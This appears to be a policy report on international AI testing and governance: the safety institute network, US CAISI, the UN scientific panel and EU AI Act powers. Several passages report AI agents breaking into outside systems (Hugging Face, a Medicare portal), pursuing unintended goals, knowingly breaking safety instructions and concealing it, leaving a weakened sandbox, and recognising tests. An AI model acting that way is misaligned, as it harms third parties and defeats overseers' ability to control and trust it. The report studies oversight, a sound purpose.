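A minister who receives only the two percentages can't tell whether the model is dangerous, and a government that prefers to do nothing can dismiss the higher figure as a product of the method. Shared evidence can bring two governments' estimates of the risk closer together only if each understands how the other produced its evidence, so governments need comparable methods before they make any agreement that depends on test results.

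Developers have their own reasons to want governments to test models in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI models to test but repeatedly objected that its methods differed from those of its American counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. A company that passes one government's test and fails another's has to guess which one to satisfy, though it can also use the discrepancy to dispute a result it dislikes.

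The Network has made progress on the simpler questions about how to evaluate models. In February 2026, members agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluators should choose deliberately between measuring a model's best possible performance and its performance in ordinary use. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists questions they had not settled, including how flexible a common report template should be and which information evaluators should share.

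Five months later, in Seoul, the members presented their first guidance document. It covers how to choose a benchmark, which settings and scoring rules to keep the same so that results can be compared, how to bring out a model's full ability, and what logs to keep. It builds on American guidance from NIST, so American work still shapes the common methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance is meant for third-party evaluators, which include private firms. The members can also follow it, but no one checks whether they do.

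Common testing methods help governments understand each other's results, but a distrustful government will still want to repeat the test on the same model. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Repeating a test is much harder with an unreleased model.

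### Ten unequal members

The members differ greatly in money and legal power. Comparable public figures exist for only some of them.

| Member | Staff or funding | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 100 staff in May 2026; 360 million pounds in government backing | Research body; companies give access voluntarily |
| United States | 10 million US dollars a year | Part of NIST; voluntary agreements with developers |
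| European Union | More than 125 staff in the AI Office in 2025, on all its tasks | Can demand information under the AI Act |
| Canada | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, announced in 2024 | Research body without power over developers |
| Australia | 29.9 million Australian dollars at its founding | Advisory; a separate regulator is planned |
| France | No separate figure | Coordinates existing public bodies |

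The British staffing and funding figures come from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The British funding figures aren't annual budgets, and the AI Office's staff includes lawyers and economists who don't test models, so the table supports only rough comparisons. Still, Canada's 10 million Canadian dollars a year is less than even the American centre receives.

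The work is also concentrated in a few countries. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both exercises in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect, Britain's testing software. Common software saves smaller members years of work and makes results easier to compare, but an error in it could mislead all of them in the same way. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing. If Britain closed its institute, the Network would lose its coordinator, its best-known software and its best access to unreleased models.

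### The American centre moves closer to the White House

The US institute has changed its name twice in eighteen months. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would remain within NIST and serve as industry's main contact in government (NIST, 2025). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The second change followed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre's abbreviation is now CAISSI, though some of its pages still use CAISI.

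Its testing continued after the first change. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The centre's international task is harder to reconcile with the Network. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The United States can pursue those aims and still agree with its partners on a sound way to score a cyber test. But those partners have reason to ask whether it supports a proposed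 standard because the method is good or because it suits American companies.

On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

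Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that a centre closer to the president might gain influence and money, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. For other governments, the line of command matters most, because Cairncross's office made the September request to withhold new models from Britain. If the White House directs the centre's staff, it can also decide what they tell foreign colleagues.

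CAISI still publishes some guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, written with the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The Network could use these practices as a starting point for common incident reports, although they are addressed to American developers.

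### Britain proposes best practice

UK AISI published its paper on technical best practice on the same day as the report about CAISI's officials. Burnham had promised at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The paper describes the institute's part in that work. The institute argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

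Under the proposal, the institute would gradually work out good practice with developers, other governments and technical bodies, including CAISI, and the results might later inform formal standards. It does not want to impose requirements.

Working this way draws on developers' knowledge of their own training systems, whose details an outside rule-maker would probably get wrong. If Britain and the United States settled on the same practices, most of the leading frontier companies would also have a single set to follow. But companies help write the practices and can then ignore them. A developer that finds a control too expensive can argue for a weaker version during drafting, and a standard that everyone accepts may require little of the least careful company. The paper's approach is more promising for identifying good practice than for enforcing it.

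### What the Network cannot do

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and has formed a body similar to the other institutes, but it does not belong to the Network. Chinese scientists take part in related work elsewhere. The steering committee named in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, all in a personal capacity. China also has a nominee on the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). These contacts let scientists agree on research problems, but they don't give the institutes a channel for comparing test results with the Chinese government.

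China's absence might make the existing members more open with one another. A group that included China could hardly discuss weaknesses in American military networks, and the United States might leave it. But the members lose more from China's absence as Chinese developers catch up, and UK AISI's tests suggest that the gap is narrowing. In 2026 it found that recent Chinese open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

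Confidential findings are hard to share, even between friendly governments. Canada's institute has argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyber tests and ways to bypass safeguards. That is a sensible rule for publication, but it does not settle which other governments should receive the withheld data, who may read it there, or whether the developer must consent. The Network has published no common procedure for sharing it. Members rely on bilateral agreements, such as the one in May 2026 under which Britain and Australia share research findings. Kenya could therefore belong to the Network and never see the results that matter most to its banks.

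When the members renamed the Network, their implicit answer to these limits was that technical work can continue while governments disagree about policy. The Paris summit supports this view, since Britain refused to sign the political statement there but helped lead the language test that the Network presented at the same event. Members have kept meeting through two changes in the American institute's name, and they finished their first guidance in July 2026.

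The record is worse for work on American companies' unreleased models. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI's list of posts shows no joint pre-release test of an American model since then, only the assessment of Kimi K3. The two institutes may have continued joint testing in private, but neither the Network nor their long technical partnership prevented the interruption of British access in September 2026.

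The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance. The members' response will look stronger if CAISI joins a new exercise on agents, especially if those agents come from an American company and are tested before release.

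## International scientific assessments of AI risk

Most governments do not belong to the Network and employ nobody who can test a frontier model. Two international bodies try to give them a common account of the evidence. One, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. Their members gather findings from researchers, companies and governments, judge how reliable those findings are, and record where experts disagree, but neither body tests models itself.

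Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN panel at its first meeting, in March 2026, that no country, company or field of research could see "the full picture alone", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. A panel can gain a fuller view only if it receives the information that countries, companies and researchers hold separately.

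### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, with the support of the other governments there. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, and it recommends no policies.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) reports that writers from several regions and disciplines drafted the interim version. They relied on published research, including some that had not been peer reviewed because the field moves too fast. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on the drafts and could record dissent. Ireland's representative dissented, calling the general tone "excessively negative". Bengio had full editorial control. The 2026 edition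 followed a similar process. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and the writers decided what to include. A government can therefore influence the text through the adviser it nominates, but it cannot remove a finding.

The February 2026 edition acknowledges gaps in the evidence. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be after release, and models had become better at telling tests from real use. Developers keep much of the relevant information private, and there was little evidence on how well most safeguards work in practice.

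Governments face what Bengio and his colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first full edition described two ways to soften the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which precautions they will take if certain evidence appears. Alternatively, governments can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which shifts the burden of missing evidence to the developer.

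### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a group of scientific experts on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. UN member states took up the idea that month in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where every member state can discuss AI policy. The panel is meant to supply the facts for those discussions.

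Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, Guterres proposed 40, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 for three years, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

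The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting and days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. It covers seven areas, including security, health, education, the economy and human rights. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models. The panel also judged evaluation methods underdeveloped and, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, called the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". By the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

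Between annual reports the panel can issue thematic briefs, which go through less scientific review. The first, on 21 September, examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions under which people might lose control of AI: a system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it can act on that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He said all three had now occurred together outside the laboratory. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) gives as the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did.

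Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of why an agent that pursues the wrong goal is a harder problem than ordinary error. As models become more competent, they make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge, but an agent with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous because it plans better. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

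Seven months earlier, the Safety Report had concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two assessments differ partly because they define the term differently. The Safety Report reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which excludes OpenAI's agents because OpenAI regained control of them. The UN panel applies it whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. But the Hugging Face attack also happened between the two publications, and an official who had read only the Safety Report would have been poorly prepared for it.

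### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the usual model for such bodies. Its 195 member governments first agree on the outline of a report. Scientists then assess the published research and write the chapters. Other experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Finally, government delegates meet the authors to approve a summary for policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. The authors also use fixed terms for uncertainty, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent.

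This procedure makes it hard for governments to disown the summary. In 2021 the delegates approved a statement that human influence on global warming is unequivocal, so any government that later disputed it would have contradicted its own delegation. The procedure also takes time and sometimes makes the summary less clear. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

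| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |
| Writers | Experts led by Bengio | 40 experts with two co-chairs | Hundreds of scientists |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appointed the members through the General Assembly | Set the outline, review drafts, approve the summary |
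| Time between full reports | About a year | A year | Five to seven years |

The climate assessment model, with its six-year cycle, does not transfer well to AI. In early 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can finish was doubling roughly every five months. If it kept doubling every five months, it would double 14 times in six years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but two doublings would be enough to make a chapter on cyberattacks obsolete. Those would take ten months, the same as the gap between the UN panel's July 2026 report and the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, for which the panel's next annual report is due.

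Climate scientists also have much better access to what they study. Weather stations, ships and satellites in many countries measure the same atmosphere, and a researcher in Nairobi can download most of the records. The corresponding records for frontier AI (training runs, internal tests, logs of what agents did) belong to a few competing companies. A frontier model may also behave differently when it is being tested, a problem climate scientists don't have with the atmosphere.

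### The case for more than one process

Pouget and colleagues wrote in August 2024, after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held with Oxford University's AI governance researchers. They argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI risk, because the requirements conflict:

- Governments accept findings more readily if they took part in producing them, but their participation slows the work and may dilute it.
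- A narrow report on advanced AI can be quick and technically deep, but many countries care more about the economic benefits of AI or about missing out on them.
- Peer review protects quality, but it excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad process over several years, with governments deeply involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists elsewhere would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. The two groups would share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would wait for the other.

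Two processes now exist, but the UN's is not the one that Pouget and colleagues recommended. The UN panel works fast, and its findings do not need UN approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains how this came about. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The General Assembly settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would make its rules.

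Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the treatment of AI risk and still fail to win over governments. They seem to have been wrong about dilution so far, since the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. The panel published that brief 26 days after OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research released their reports on the attack. It could not have moved that quickly if 193 governments had needed to approve each line.

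Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying in July that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". He offered the panel as the remedy. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." But he was warning against any drift from dialogue towards global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither the American nor the Chinese government has had to accept or reject any of the panel's findings, so the panel can tell each of them what leading scientists think but not what the other government believes. Abraham and colleagues' model of the race suggests that they need to know both.

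Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent host for the narrower report and compared three candidates. They rated the OECD as the most competent; the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, as the most independent; and the network of AI safety institutes as the least likely to suffer from political disputes. The last rating looks less credible now that the United States has been absent from the joint tests and the White House has asked for new models to be kept from Britain. UK AISI still provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition, so the Safety Report continues to depend largely on one government.

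Bengio's position in both bodies makes coordination easy. It also makes their agreement weaker confirmation than agreement between separately led groups would be.

### Criticism of representation and scope

The interim Safety Report drew on a few dozen countries, most of them wealthy, and Britain alone set its procedures. The report also left out systems such as facial recognition that already affect many people. The UN panel is partly a response to these complaints. In the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, argues that countries across Africa and the wider Global South have every reason to insist on it, because they mostly use models built elsewhere and may bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

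Others think the UN has let the same narrow concerns take over. An article in IPS Journal complained that, apart from state representatives, the Security Council heard only from company chiefs and Bengio in September, when it could have invited Ressa too, and that the briefing ignored work and inequality. The article concedes that the Council's mandate is limited to peace and security. The complaint is a weak criticism of the panel, because the July report covers the economy, human rights and children's safety, but a better criticism of which findings reach the most powerful audience.

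The panel's independence is also in dispute. Oweke points out that four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ressa had defended the panel in July, saying that its scientists came from 37 countries and that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to enter the report, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This is a good reply to a charge of national bias but a weaker one to a charge about money, since scientists from 37 countries may still rely on the same few funders.

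Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the most detailed criticism of the first brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel chose this case and treated it as a problem specific to agents. In their view, nothing technical failed, and a harmful shortcut was the logical route because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left its norms weak. They consider the agents' messages plausible text that is no evidence of intentions, and they object that the panel disclaimed any belief in humanlike minds but then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the sake of the group.

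Some of this disagreement is about words. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut because its training and task favoured one is roughly what researchers mean by a misaligned agent. The panel also did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The complaint about motives is stronger, because the panel's more serious conclusion, that agents knowingly break rules and conceal it, depends on how the agents' messages are interpreted as well as on what the agents did.

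The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Tucker and colleagues want to hold companies liable, which requires no theory of what goes on inside a model. The panel discussed liability but noted that it can be hard to prove causation or decide what counts as reasonable care, and that losses could be too large for one firm to cover. The size of losses matters little for the incidents so far, since a court could put a price on the damage at Hugging Face and OpenAI could pay it. But the threat of a lawsuit would be a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe whose damage exceeded a company's whole value, so a government that feared such a catastrophe would need rules that apply beforehand.

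### What a panel can learn from published evidence

According to Oweke, the UN panel's task is to synthesise existing research. Most states lack the expertise even to interpret the public evidence, so a good synthesis would remove much of their ignorance. For example, a telecoms regulator in a small country cannot tell which of several conflicting test results to believe, and a panel can explain what each one measured. A synthesis would help the American government least, since its evaluators already see models that the panel does not.

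The first brief shows what a panel can and cannot assess from published evidence. The panel could write about the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had let outside experts investigate it and publish their findings. When the brief appeared, OpenAI and the Australian government already knew about the intrusion into the Medicare portal, but the public did not learn of it until days later. A panel confined to published sources could not have used the case, although it would have supported the panel's point that such behaviour was not isolated and could cross borders. Anthropic's figures on how often Mythos 5.1 left a weakened sandbox likewise came out about ten weeks after the model's launch.

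Company employees can narrow the gap a little. Industry advisers contributed to the interim Safety Report, and the UN panel's four members from technology firms presumably know things that outsiders do not. But an expert bound by a confidentiality agreement can at most hint that a draft is wrong. Colleagues cannot cite or check the hint and may wonder whether it serves the employer's interests.

Pouget and colleagues found that the interim Safety Report had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. They suggested that trusted intermediaries collect companies' test results, usage statistics and records of harm, remove sensitive details, and pass on the rest. They thought AI safety institutes were well suited to this role. But an intermediary has nothing to pass on if a company or its government withholds the model, as happened to Britain in September 2026. CAISI had better access but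 had stopped publishing its results.

The panel could instead send a few members to read confidential evidence and report only their conclusions. This would help most when the secret is a dangerous detail, such as a step in making a pathogen, and governments need to know only that a model can supply it. But the report's readers would have to take those conclusions on trust, which they don't have to do with a published synthesis. Companies and governments would also have to trust the members who see the evidence. OpenAI might refuse to show its logs to a scientist who works for a competitor, and the US government might refuse to share a cyber evaluation with a panel that includes nationals of rival states.

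No arrangement of this kind would produce evidence that does not yet exist, such as a dependable measure of whether a model will follow instructions in untested situations. Guterres seems to accept that synthesis is only a beginning. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, and that they should use it to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. The panel cannot oblige a developer to hand over a model or a log, so new evidence of that kind has to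 come from companies that volunteer it or governments that can demand it.

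## The EU AI Act's power to demand information from developers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand this kind of evidence by questioning the developer of a frontier model or testing the model, and it can fine a company that refuses access or gives misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and its only publicly known use of these powers so far has been to ask questions.

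Under a voluntary agreement, a government sees what the developer is willing to show. After their agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In the same position, UK AISI could only have asked again. A law also covers developers that would never sign an agreement, and it can give their employees a way to report to the regulator. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which engineers and contractors can give the AI Office information that their managers have not disclosed.

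### Which models the rules cover

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of training computation as a substitute. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Using 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would take about twelve days.

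The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the computing power threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before anyone knows what it can do. Better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, so the Commission may also designate models below the threshold.

Developers of these models have had four main duties since August 2025, under Article 55:

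- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model, and in most cases to let outside evaluators test it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

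The AI Act accepts either outside testing or a developer's own tests. The code makes outside testing an obligation, though Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has described it as an obligation under the Act. Developers also don't need permission to release a model. As Farrell points out, the Act requires a check before certain AI systems used in hiring or policing go on sale, but not before the release of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

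### From questions to fines

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documents and answers | Requests in August and November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | None |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None |
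| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission may test a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reproduces the detailed rules on how developers must give access and how the Commission chooses its experts. These rules have been in force since 10 August.

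A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The 15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million, which might otherwise find a small percentage easy to pay. Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU, who answers to the AI Office. The Commission can threaten the company's European sales and calculate a fine from its worldwide income, so it does not need to send inspectors abroad.

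### What the Commission has asked

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Its safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the theft to be prevented included theft by an AI (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Separate requests covered copyright and training data.

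TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies that Virkkunen did not name. The EU has answers from both American and Chinese developers, given under the same law, which neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have. How much the Chinese companies disclosed is not public.

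Lawyers and reporters differ on how binding the August requests were. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, a company may ignore a simple request without penalty. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* treats requests to developers of general-purpose models as binding and says developers can be fined for ignoring one. Euractiv agrees that companies must answer, but says they can be fined only after a second request. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, so nobody has had to settle the point.

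The summer's incidents led to another round of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the news became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI probably gave a day's notice at most, since it announced its role the day after tracing the attack. Even so, the Commission was much better informed about these break-ins than the Australian government was about the Medicare breach.

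Virkkunen still lacked an overall picture. On 6 November the AI Office asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The AI Office also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

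The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

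### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Formal proceedings would raise a difficult legal question, because the agents broke out during tests, and Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption covers these tests.

The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and that this duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also offers less protection to a developer that was testing a model it already sold in Europe. But a court might read Article 55 more narrowly, as a duty that begins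 with the sale and then requires the developer to look back at how it built the model.

The answer will affect much more than these two cases, because companies may use their strongest models in-house for months before release. On the lawyers' reading, the Commission could learn about that use only after the company had decided to sell the model, and might never learn about a model kept in-house. On the other reading, the Act would give European officials information about frontier development that most governments lack.

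### Who would use the powers

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. UK AISI had about 100 staff in total at around the same time and had no law to enforce. The AI Office's 40 safety staff have to read reports and replies from about ten frontier developers, follow up on incidents, and prepare for cases against companies that can afford large legal teams. They would also have to test the models or supervise the people who do.

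Farrell criticised the office's contracts for technology specialists, which must be renewed every year and end after six years at most. Experts who could earn far more at a developer have little reason to accept those terms. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office has at least filled its long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, appointing Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

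Outside experts can make up for part of the shortage. The Commission has offered 9 million euros for model evaluations by third parties, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one ground for testing a model. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

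National governments insisted that the scientific panel include at least one expert from each member state and that 80 per cent of its seats go to people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, thought this would make it harder to recruit people who had themselves uncovered risks in frontier models. Most members were academics, but this does not prove Zenner right, because some academics are excellent testers. Still, a national quota is poorly suited to finding people with a scarce skill.

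The Commission gained the right to test frontier models before it had the capacity to do so at scale. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced a call in July 2026 to strengthen Europe's evaluation capacity, especially for cyber risks, aiming to have it ready by 2027. Until then, the Commission can demand access to a model but may need contractors to learn much from it.

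### What Brussels may tell other governments

Other governments would benefit from what the Commission learns, but Article 78 of the Act requires it to protect trade secrets, source code and information related to public security. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate secrecy. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so even with such an agreement they might not be allowed to receive a developer's replies. Australia's planned regulator would fit the wording better.

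The Commission can share information more freely when it is not confidential. It can issue warnings, share its testing methods through the Network, and probably publish a count of incidents that reveals no company secrets. A finance ministry in Nairobi would learn something from an official count of how often AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, even without the names. The Commission also sent developers guidance on how outside evaluations should work with its August requests, and other governments could adopt it.

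Looser confidentiality rules would not necessarily spread more knowledge, because a company that expects its answers to reach a rival's government will write them as narrowly as its lawyers allow.

### Audits in Illinois, registration in New York

American states are also creating legal duties for developers. Illinois has chosen audits by outside firms, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state. Officials can use a register to see which companies to question, and an audit can reveal that a company ignores its own safety policy, though the auditor learns more than the state does. Article 92 goes further because it lets public officials test the model themselves. But the state laws have the advantage of applying in the country where most frontier developers work, and developers can't avoid them by staying out of Europe.

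### Models that never come to Europe

A developer that does not sell a model in the EU mostly escapes the Act. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next models for images and text out of the EU because of unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute was over data protection. The AI Office likewise had at best a weak claim to see Mythos 5.1 while it was not on the European market, although its absence was due more to the US government's wishes than to European law. Farrell argues that the Act applies from the start of training if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe later, but a company can avoid this by not announcing such a plan.

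Developers would lose little money by withholding a single model from the EU for a few months, but giving up a market of about 450 million people would be expensive, especially for companies that need revenue to pay for data centres. It would cost them even more if several large markets set the same conditions. A threat to withhold models is therefore weaker against the Act as a whole than against its use on one very dangerous model, the case in which the Commission would most want information.

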